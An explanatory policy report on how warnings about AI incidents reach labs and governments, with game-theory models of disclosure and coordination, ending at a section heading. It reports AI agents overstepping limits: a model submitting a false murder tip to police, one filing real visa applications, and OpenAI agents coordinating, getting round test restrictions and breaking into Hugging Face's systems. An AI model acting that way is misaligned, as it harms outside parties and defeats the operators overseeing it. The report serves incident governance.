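# Turning warnings about AI incidents into coordinated responses by labs and governments

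## What counts as a warning, and the steps from warning to response

On 7 October 2026, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that 81 days earlier its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the police department's site for unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September, nine days before telling the police. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*.

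When an AI system does harm, or nearly does, the company running it is often the first to find out, and the people who could protect others find out when the company tells them. Turning warnings into coordinated responses means getting that information to those people in time for them to use it, and getting several of them to act together. The main companies involved are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models. Many of the events of 2026 involved their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little human supervision. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the lab.

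### Warnings, incidents and near-misses

A warning is information that an AI incident has happened, is happening or is likely, sent to someone who could act on it. An odd entry in a lab's logs is a sign of trouble, but it becomes a warning only when somebody passes it on. In *How to warn*, a study of warnings to Western governments about violent conflict and mass atrocities, Meyer and Otto (2016) argued for distinguishing signs and indications from actual warnings. Otherwise, after a disaster, people can easily count every overlooked clue as a warning that somebody ignored.

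"Incident" is harder to define. In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set on it. Most official definitions are narrower, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that they differ on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act uses a similar list to define a "serious incident" but sets a higher threshold. For example, disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also mostly requires actual harm. It makes an exception when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls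 in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception. New York has adopted California's definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses a much broader definition that includes alleged harm and near harm.

Whether another of Anthropic's cases counts as an incident depends on the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. This was probably not an incident if the definition requires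 harm, but it clearly was if crossing a limit is enough, though it could count as one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the questions that no definition has settled.

A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so, so what counts as a near-miss depends on how "incident" is defined. The Philadelphia tip is a near-miss if an incident requires harm, but it may be an incident if breaching a limit is enough. Some researchers avoid this problem by using one word for both, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does in its working definition.

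Near-misses matter to outsiders because the same weakness may exist elsewhere. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. They rated the resulting harm at 2 to 3 on a severity scale where 5 is catastrophic, but thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the vulnerability. Other high-risk industries collect such cases systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

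### When the AI system is the source

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an "SI control incident". The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for advanced AI. According to the National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise a stated or implied policy, control or security measure that the operator put in place to define the task or maintain human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

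The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and it has left its task without anyone breaking into it. One event can be both. If an agent gets into another company's servers, that company has also suffered an ordinary security breach. NIST staff had drawn a looser distinction in May in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), between cases with AI as the object, such as the theft of a model, and cases with AI as the subject. The "subject" group included cases where criminals use a model to help build a weapon. Those are not control incidents, because the model is doing what somebody told it to do.

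The difference changes who needs warning. A company under attack is the victim and has good reason to want the intruder out. In a control incident, the operator has the logs and can shut the system down, while the victim may be an outsider who has noticed nothing. The operator is then best placed to give the warning, but also has the most to explain about its own conduct.

The definition has weaknesses. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, which excludes actions an agent takes when it obeys a prompt injection (hostile text planted where the agent will read it). One of the complaints in TechRadar is that the damage to the affected company may be the same either way. An event's category can also depend on its cause, which is often unknown on the first day.

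Implied limits also make incidents hard to classify. Anthropic had forbidden the model in the Philadelphia test from opening or logging in to accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Unless a false murder tip counts as destructive, the model broke no explicit rule. Whether this was a control incident is therefore much less clear than it is for the visa applications. The answer depends on what the operator left unsaid and how much weight one gives the word "significant".

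### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they were the same thing. The best short account of the difference is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It compares the three along four lines:

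| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving the authority a view of safety and security | Containing the damage and repairing it |
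| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Confusing them leads to bad design. If anything a lab says in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, the lab's lawyers will tell its engineers to say less, and the forum will lose the early, half-understood findings it exists to collect. If lawmakers who want those findings write a reporting duty broad enough to catch every anomaly, the authority will receive so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. If a form due within days asks for a root cause, engineers will usually have to guess or file late. A government that has made reporting compulsory may also believe it has prepared for an incident when it has only arranged to hear about one. The Forum's brief explicitly distinguishes the capacity to receive reports from the capacity to act on them.

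The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, and its preference for narrow duties suits them. The sharpest disagreement is over near-misses. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for these, and the US agencies also ask for near-miss reports on a voluntary basis. The think tank GovAI, whose work Hoefer cites, recommends extending reporting regimes to cover near-misses. The three-way distinction applies under either approach, because it concerns what each channel is for, not how much should go through it.

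### The responders, and eight steps

The parties who can act on a warning want different things from it. A lab wants to contain the damage and fix the fault, but it also has reason to be careful about what it writes down because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer. Other labs want enough technical detail to look for the same fault in their own models. Regulators want complete reports that they can compare across companies. Security agencies want to hear quickly so that they can protect other systems, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, need transcripts and access to the model to reproduce what happened. Foreign governments want first of all to be notified.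 OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal.

There are eight steps between the event and a finished response. At each step, the person who has the information is often not the person who has the power to act.

| Step | What has to happen | Who holds the information | Who holds the power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees that something went wrong | Usually the lab, in its logs; sometimes only the person harmed | The lab, which can stop the system |
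| Disclose | Whoever noticed tells someone outside | The lab | The lab, which chooses whom to tell and when, unless a law settles it |
| Receive | The message reaches a person whose job it is to handle it | The sender, and whoever opens the message | The receiving organisation |
| Assess | Someone judges whether the warning is true and how serious it is | The lab has the logs, the victim knows the damage, an agency may know of similar cases | The recipient, as far as the lab hands over evidence |
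| Escalate | The warning goes to a higher or wider authority | The officials who assessed it | The same officials, since their superiors see only what they pass up |
| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | Advisers with the details; the decision-maker has a summary | Lab executives, regulators or ministers |
| Act | People shut down, repair, block or alert | Engineers at the lab and at the victim | The lab over its model, each owner over its own systems |
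| Check | Someone confirms that the action worked | The lab | The lab, or an outside auditor or regulator with access |

At first, the lab has both the facts and the power to act on them. Once a warning goes outside the lab, formal authority moves to officials, but most of the evidence stays with the lab. A government can order a shutdown if it has the legal power to do so, but it will normally need the lab's engineers to carry it out.

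The lab does not see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the cases Gomez and colleagues describe, a developer may see its model help someone towards a chemical or biological weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see what happens next because any harm occurs outside its systems.

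Separating the steps also shows how long each one takes. In Philadelphia, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, and the other nine passed before the company told the police. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only those last nine days.

### The warning-response gap

People can receive a warning in good time and still fail to act on it. Scholars of war and diplomacy call this the warning-response gap. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) observed that specialists disagree about much in preventive diplomacy but agree that it cannot succeed without early warning. Forecasts of conflict improved over the following decade, but forecasters still complained that decision-makers did not use them.

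Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, came to doubt that a lack of political will explained why leaders failed to act on warnings of conflict. He had noticed how often people said, about the Rwandan genocide for example, that leaders had disregarded good warnings, and he questioned whether the warnings had been so plentiful or so good. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because the recipient doesn't notice it, doesn't believe it, or accepts it but does nothing. Success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relation between the source and the recipient, according to *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019). Officials may treat the same message very differently depending on whether it comes from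 a desk officer in their ministry or a foreign correspondent.

Receiving, believing, prioritising and acting on a warning are separate steps, and a failure at each needs its own remedy. An official who doubts a warning needs better evidence or a source with a better record. One who believes it but has ten other urgent files needs a rule about which comes first. One who gives it top priority but has no means of acting on it needs a plan made earlier, and this may be the most common failure. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* notes that even robust early warning systems are seldom connected to actions tailored to prevention. Attributing all of these failures to a lack of "political will" gives little help in fixing any of them.

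The comparison with AI is imperfect. Conflict warnings mostly come from observers, whereas a warning about an AI incident often comes from the company responsible, which has the best evidence and a motive to play the incident down. Anthropic wrote that the Philadelphia tip and its other cases had "minimal real-world impact"; the police said the city took the matter very seriously. George and Holl also had in mind crises that build slowly, but according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. An official would then have to receive, believe, rank and act on a warning within hours.

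## Why labs and governments hold back: the incentives

Speed is one obstacle, and incentives are another. People who hold a warning may benefit from keeping it to themselves, and people who receive it may benefit from waiting. Two small models from economics and one from weather forecasting show how a true warning can go unsent, arrive too vague to use, or lead to no action, even when everyone acts in good faith and does what makes sense from their own position. The numbers below are illustrations chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of what any real lab or government stands to lose.

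### When silence costs less than reporting

Suppose a lab discovers that its agent has got into another company's computers. Call the cost of reporting this R, the chance that outsiders will find out anyway d, and the penalty for having concealed it P. A lab that looks only at its own costs reports when

R < d × P

Suppose reporting an incident is certain to cost a lab 20, while staying silent costs it 60 if the incident is discovered, which has a one in five chance of happening. Silence then costs 12 on average, less than reporting, so the lab stays silent.

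Kaplow and Shavell (1991) developed the rule in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, with polluters and similar offenders in mind. In their model, an authority catches only some of the people who do harm, and offenders confess if the sanction for confessing is no greater than the average sanction they would face by keeping quiet. If the authority sets the two equal, offenders confess, the harmful act is no more tempting than before, and the authority saves the expense of investigating people who have already confessed.

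Any of three changes could lead the lab in the example to report. The first is a safe harbour, a promise that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter. If that halves R, the loss from reporting, to 10, the lab loses less by reporting than the 12 it expects to lose by staying silent. The second is better outside detection. If d, the chance of discovery, doubles to 0.4, the expected loss from silence rises to 24, while the loss from reporting stays at 20. Third, a regulator could raise the penalty, P, but at the original chance of discovery it would have to exceed 100.

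The two remedies have different effects on how hard the lab tries to avoid incidents. Originally, the lab lost 12 on average from an incident, because it stayed silent and silence meant a smaller loss than reporting. With the safe harbour it loses 10, and with better detection it loses 20. Both remedies lead the lab to report, but the safe harbour slightly weakens its incentive to prevent incidents, while better detection strengthens it. This is an argument for attaching conditions to safe harbours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as protections for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct the problem, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

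In Kaplow and Shavell's model, R is a fine that the authority can set as it likes, but much of a lab's R comes from other sources. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed four worries: commercial secrets reaching competitors, damage to reputation, legal liability, and disclosing information while rivals do not. A safe harbour addresses only liability. If liability makes up 6 of the 20, even complete immunity leaves R at 14, and the lab still doesn't report. Anonymous reporting would help with reputation, but Kolt and colleagues noted that readers may be able to identify the lab from the evaluations its report describes.

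Experience with cybersecurity breaches mostly fits the inequality. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) attributes the large number of reports under California's early breach law to firms having few compensation claims to fear. Even so, according to *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, fewer than 0.05% of American companies notified a breach over an eight-year period, while 88% of the companies in a British survey had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the American data were incomplete and some companies had not noticed their breaches. The same study found that reputational damage was a major reason for breaking the notification laws and that companies complied when sanctions were enforced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that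 insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability, and that firms then bury forensic findings that might be evidence of negligence.

Raising d and P creates a problem, because an auditor who finds an unreported incident usually cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never knew. A regulator that punishes every unreported incident will punish firms that honestly missed one, but if it punishes only proven concealment, firms gain by not looking too hard. Laube and Böhme included this ambiguity in their model and found that, even under optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, it may be difficult to set sanctions at a level where the law does more good than harm. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that a duty to disclose the results of AI safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Most of the delay over the Philadelphia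 tip came before Anthropic had noticed it, so a rule that discouraged looking could easily add more delay than it removed.

The inequality fits one of the 2026 cases better than the other. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped the restrictions on a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had itself detected and stopped the intrusion, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, so d was close to 1 and OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The Philadelphia case is harder to explain this way. The tip was in a spam folder, and the chance that the police would trace it to Anthropic must have been small, but the company told them anyway. Perhaps it expected a leak, or thought a reputation for candour was worth more than the embarrassment.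 Or perhaps the people who decided thought the police ought to know, a motive the inequality leaves out.

The policy argument after the Hugging Face breach was largely about which side of the inequality to change. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker preferred the product-recall model, where firms have incentives to come forward and also face credible consequences if they don't. Parker's approach seems better, because at d = 0 the lab in the example would stay silent however small R became, unless reporting cost it nothing.

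### Why a true report may be vague

A lab that reports an incident can still describe it vaguely. "We are investigating unexpected behaviour" can be true of a trivial fault or a disaster. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed why a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will speak in broad categories, and why the receiver can still believe what the sender says.

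Suppose the severity of an incident is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows it. The regulator wants a response equal to the severity. The lab, which bears much of the cost of any response, wants one 0.1 weaker. Each dislikes a response more the further it is from the one it wants, whether stronger or weaker. The regulator cannot check what the lab tells it.

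Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. When the severity is 0.6, the lab wants a response of 0.5, so it would report 0.5 if the regulator took reports at face value. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the lab would then subtract 0.2, and before long the reported figures would no longer indicate severity.

Broad categories can last. Suppose the lab has two messages, "minor" and "serious", and switches from one to the other at some severity t. A regulator who hears "minor" knows only that the severity lies between 0 and t, and its best response is the middle of that range, t/2. After "serious" its best response is (1 + t)/2. For the switching point to hold, a lab whose incident has a severity of exactly t must not care which message it sends. The response it wants, t − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two it can get:

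t − 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (2t + 1)/4

Multiplying by 4 gives 4t − 0.4 = 2t + 1, so t = 0.7. The regulator responds at 0.35 to "minor" and at 0.85 to "serious". A lab at 0.7 wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses. A lab below 0.7 prefers the response to "minor", and a lab above 0.7 prefers the response to "serious", so neither has a reason to send the wrong message.

Dean (2017) works out the general case, on a slightly different scale, in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University. If the two sides' interests differ by *a*, the split between two messages falls at ½ + 2*a*. At a difference of 0.2, the split is at 0.9. At 0.25 it reaches 1, so the word "minor" covers every possible incident and the regulator learns nothing. When the interests are closer, more than two messages are possible. There can be *n* messages if 2*a* × *n*(*n* − 1) is less than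 1, which allows at most two when *a* is 0.1 and at most seven when *a* is 0.01. Whatever the difference, there is always a stable outcome in which the lab says anything at all and the regulator ignores it.

The categories are uneven in width. With seven messages, the mildest covers severities from 0 to about 0.26, and the gravest covers only those above about 0.98. A lab that wants a weak response is believable when it admits that an incident is very bad, but its reassurances reveal less about severity. In the two-message case, an incident with a severity of 0.69 brings a response of 0.35, about half of what the regulator would have chosen had it known the severity. A trivial incident of 0.05 brings the same response, which is far more than either side wants.

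So the lab suffers from its own vagueness too. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the lab learns how bad the incident is, both parties would choose the arrangement with the most categories. This is a reason to settle what the severity grades mean before an incident happens. Dean points out that the words themselves carry no meaning and that the names of football teams would do as well. If the parties' interests differ by 0.1, only two grades will be credible, even on a form with ten.

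A lab may also want a stronger response than the regulator does, for example when it reports a fault in a rival's model or wants a general slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies backed slower development and President Trump dismissed the idea, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. If the difference in preferences is the same size as before but in the opposite direction, the split falls at 0.3. "Serious" then covers everything above 0.3, and officials are right to discount it.

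A regulator with some evidence of its own may get worse reports from labs. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that a sender's messages can become less informative when the receiver has an independent but imperfect signal of the truth. Roughly, a lab with a fairly serious incident runs less risk in calling it minor, because the regulator's own evidence will keep the response from being far too weak. In the disclosure model, outside detection always helps because labs find it harder to hide that an incident happened. A rough outside estimate of how bad the incident was may instead tempt the lab to leave the regulator to work out the rest.

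### Who acts on a ten per cent warning

Suppose a clear, honest warning gives a 10% chance of serious harm unless somebody acts. Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding whether to act on a warning like this. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the probability of the harm is p, then the average loss from doing nothing is p × L, while acting always costs C. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

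*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour at $10 each lose $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might have been false.

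Three responders who all believe the same 10% warning about an AI system can reach different conclusions:

| Responder and action | Cost of acting | Avoidable loss | Ratio | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab, withdrawing its main model | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | Waits |
| Another lab, searching its logs for the same fault | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | Acts |
| A security agency, alerting other operators | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | Acts |

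None of the three has made a mistake. The first lab would lose 10 on average by waiting and 30 by acting. Trying to convince it that the warning is true would be pointless, because it already agrees. It might take an action that would lose it less, such as withdrawing one feature for a few days.

The loss in the rule includes only the damage that acting would prevent. If somebody has already stolen a copy of the model, withdrawing the original may avert half the damage or none of it. If it averts half, the first lab's ratio doubles to 0.60. The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the lab itself would lose 100 and outsiders would lose another 900 that the lab will never pay for. Counting everyone's losses, the ratio is 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and a 10% warning is far above it. Waiting then serves the lab's interests but is much worse for everyone else. Liability law reduces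 this conflict by making the lab pay for more of the damage, but it also raises the cost of reporting.

Low thresholds also make people stop listening to warnings. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of warnings that people obey rises with the threshold for issuing them, so forecasters who warn only above 60% see 60% of their warnings obeyed. Assuming that acting costs very little compared with the loss and that all forecast probabilities are equally common, they found that the best threshold was about 58%, whereas the simple rule would put it close to zero. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and an audience with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold helped much less, reducing the expected cost by under 5%. Serious AI incidents probably belong in that group.

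Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters state the probability and leave each user to apply their own ratio. Anyone who just says "act now" is guessing at the recipients' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. The advice also applies to AI, but AI probabilities are much harder to check. Weather forecasters issue enough forecasts to compare them with how often it rained. A lab that puts the chance of an agent escaping its controls at 10% has few comparable cases behind the figure, so an official may reasonably wonder whether it should have been 2% or 40%. That uncertainty makes almost no difference to what the security agency in the table should do, but it determines whether the first lab should act.

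### A pause that everyone benefits from and each lab pays for

Some responses only work if several labs take part. Suppose five labs train their agents in a similar way, and one finds that the method teaches agents to ignore limits. Pausing to fix it costs a lab 30. Each lab that pauses reduces the expected damage to the five labs by 60 in total, or 12 each.

Suppose each of five labs would lose 30 by pausing, and each pause would benefit every lab by 12. A lab that pauses alone ends up 18 worse off. If all five pause, each ends up 30 better off, but a lab that continues while the other four pause gains 48. Each lab does better by continuing whatever the others do, so none pauses, even though all five would prefer that everyone did. This is true even if the warning is accurate and every lab believes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among states, which benefit when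 other countries restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages. Some may sign an agreement and secretly continue developing the capabilities it restricts.

Competition makes things worse, since a lab that stops gives its rivals time to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what they all have at stake. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner and being more likely to win. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. An accord that audits safety work but lets labs choose how much computing power to put into research can lower the risk, but it doesn't slow the race, because labs still gain as much from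 speed. The labs do slow to the best common pace under an ideal form of open source, in which they all publish every advance immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds. However, it is hard to imagine labs publishing their most dangerous findings this way.

*Prizes* is about the general speed of research. A pause after an incident is usually shorter than a general slowdown and may have a definite end, so it should be easier to agree on, but it faces the same kind of free-rider problem.

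*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, where the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold. A firm that pauses leaves its rival alone at the frontier, but the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. The first firm can count on that caution, so pausing alone guarantees it a certain payoff. This guarantee strengthens the case for pausing earlier in the game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice for two states, which can race towards superintelligence or pause. It calculates how harmful an uncontrolled system would have to be for pausing to serve a state's own interest, given the gap in capabilities between the states and the advantage the winner would gain.

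The disagreement depends largely on how much the players fear the disaster compared with losing. In the example of the five labs, if each lab's pause were worth 35 to that lab instead of 12, all five would pause without an agreement. In that situation, a frightening warning can achieve what would otherwise require a treaty. A warning about a moderate harm that falls mainly on outsiders won't have that effect, and most of the incidents of 2026 were of that kind. Anthropic has at least been willing to go first. It delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back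 when something looks wrong. By the arithmetic above, when harms are moderate, developers will mostly have to be required to do so.

### Repeated dealings, proof and divided organisations

The disclosure and vagueness models describe a single incident between two parties who will never meet again, but labs and regulators deal with each other for years. Suppose that a regulator who catches the earlier lab (R = 20, d = 0.2, P = 60) hiding one incident will distrust and investigate it from then on, adding 50 to the lab's losses. The total penalty for being caught is then 110, so the expected penalty for silence is 22, which is more than R, and the lab reports. Kolt and colleagues suggested creating a similar long-term incentive deliberately. Labs would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith.

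A lab's reputation also matters to recruits and customers, and Amodei expects this to push rivals into copying good practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If he is right, a lab gains something privately from candour and caution, and R is smaller than it looks. How much smaller depends on whether recruits and customers can tell a careful lab that reports many incidents from a careless one that has many to report. At the moment they mostly can't, so the lab that reports more may look worse.

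The second model changes most when labs can prove how severe an incident was. Labs stay vague in that model because the regulator cannot check what they say. If they can hand over logs that establish severity, those with the mildest incidents will do so to avoid a needlessly strong response. The regulator will assume that the remaining incidents are worse, which gives the labs with the next mildest incidents a reason to hand over their logs too. This continues until the regulator takes silence as an admission that an incident was among the most severe. The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know that there was an incident. A lab can then still conceal it, because silence looks the same as having nothing to report.

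Kaplow and Shavell also concluded that, when offences differ in gravity, an authority should examine people who confess to minor offences more often than those who confess to grave ones, since nobody gains by exaggerating their own guilt. For AI incidents, this means auditing reports marked "minor" more often than those marked "serious". An agency short of staff will be inclined to spend all its time on the serious ones instead.

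Finally, labs and governments are made up of people with different incentives. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* models a firm in which a manager may commit an offence and a board decides whether to investigate. If the board finds the offence and reports it, the firm gets a reduced sanction and the manager may be prosecuted. A safe harbour for the company therefore does not protect the person with the most to hide, who may also be best placed to keep the news from the board. In an AI lab, the engineer who found the fault, the executive who approved the release and the lawyer who reads the draft report each have their own R.

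Governments divide in the same way. A security agency with a ratio of 0.02 will want to act on the 10% warning at once. An economics ministry focused mainly on the cost of a shutdown may put the ratio at 0.30 and want to wait. If neither can overrule the other, the government does nothing, and the lab that sent the warning may conclude that nobody believed it.

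## How labs notice incidents and decide whom to tell

A lab can weigh the drawbacks of reporting an incident only once it knows that it has one. In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times and each time treated the problem as smaller than it was. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and warned the public before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

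### The Hugging Face breach as a series of warnings

Agents taking an internal test of hacking skills got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They were looking for material to help them solve the test. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

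The first sign came around 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and also found the agents' messages, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses they knew about. The next day, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the public internet.

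On 5 July, responders repaired the server much as they would have after any intrusion. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and responders had come across them again in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about them or see why they mattered. JFrog heard within a day because OpenAI had a routine for software flaws, but OpenAI had no equivalent routine for agents working together to get round their limits.

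After the attack began, the two companies saw the same event from opposite ends.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which detects an intruder | Nothing about the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice and says it has reported the attack to law enforcement | That someone's AI agents attacked Hugging Face |
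| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data | That it might be a victim |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | That its agents have misbehaved, but not that they attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to cancel them | That its agents were probably the attackers |
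| 21 July | OpenAI goes public | |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, does not give the exact day the company contained the attack. It says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which fits OpenAI's date of 13 July for the agents' last actions there. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data and did not know which model the attacker had used. It advised users to replace their access tokens anyway.

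Its investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours a review that would usually have taken days. A company without a suitable model ready would probably have warned its users later.

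The two companies made the connection almost by accident. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI has not said when Hugging Face found that address. If Hugging Face found it before 16 July, telling OpenAI privately could have saved up to four days.

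Press accounts differ from the companies' reports on a few points. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, not 17 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies described different means of entry. OpenAI cited stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability, while Hugging Face cited a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report describes both as parts of one attack.

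OpenAI published its first account one day after making the connection, though *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that reporting was not mandatory. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It plans to set triggers in advance that require staff to escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan also specifies which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause a test or notify outsiders. Under these rules, the June alert would probably have gone to someone more senior, because the responders had already found agents coordinating.

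### One disclosure leads to others

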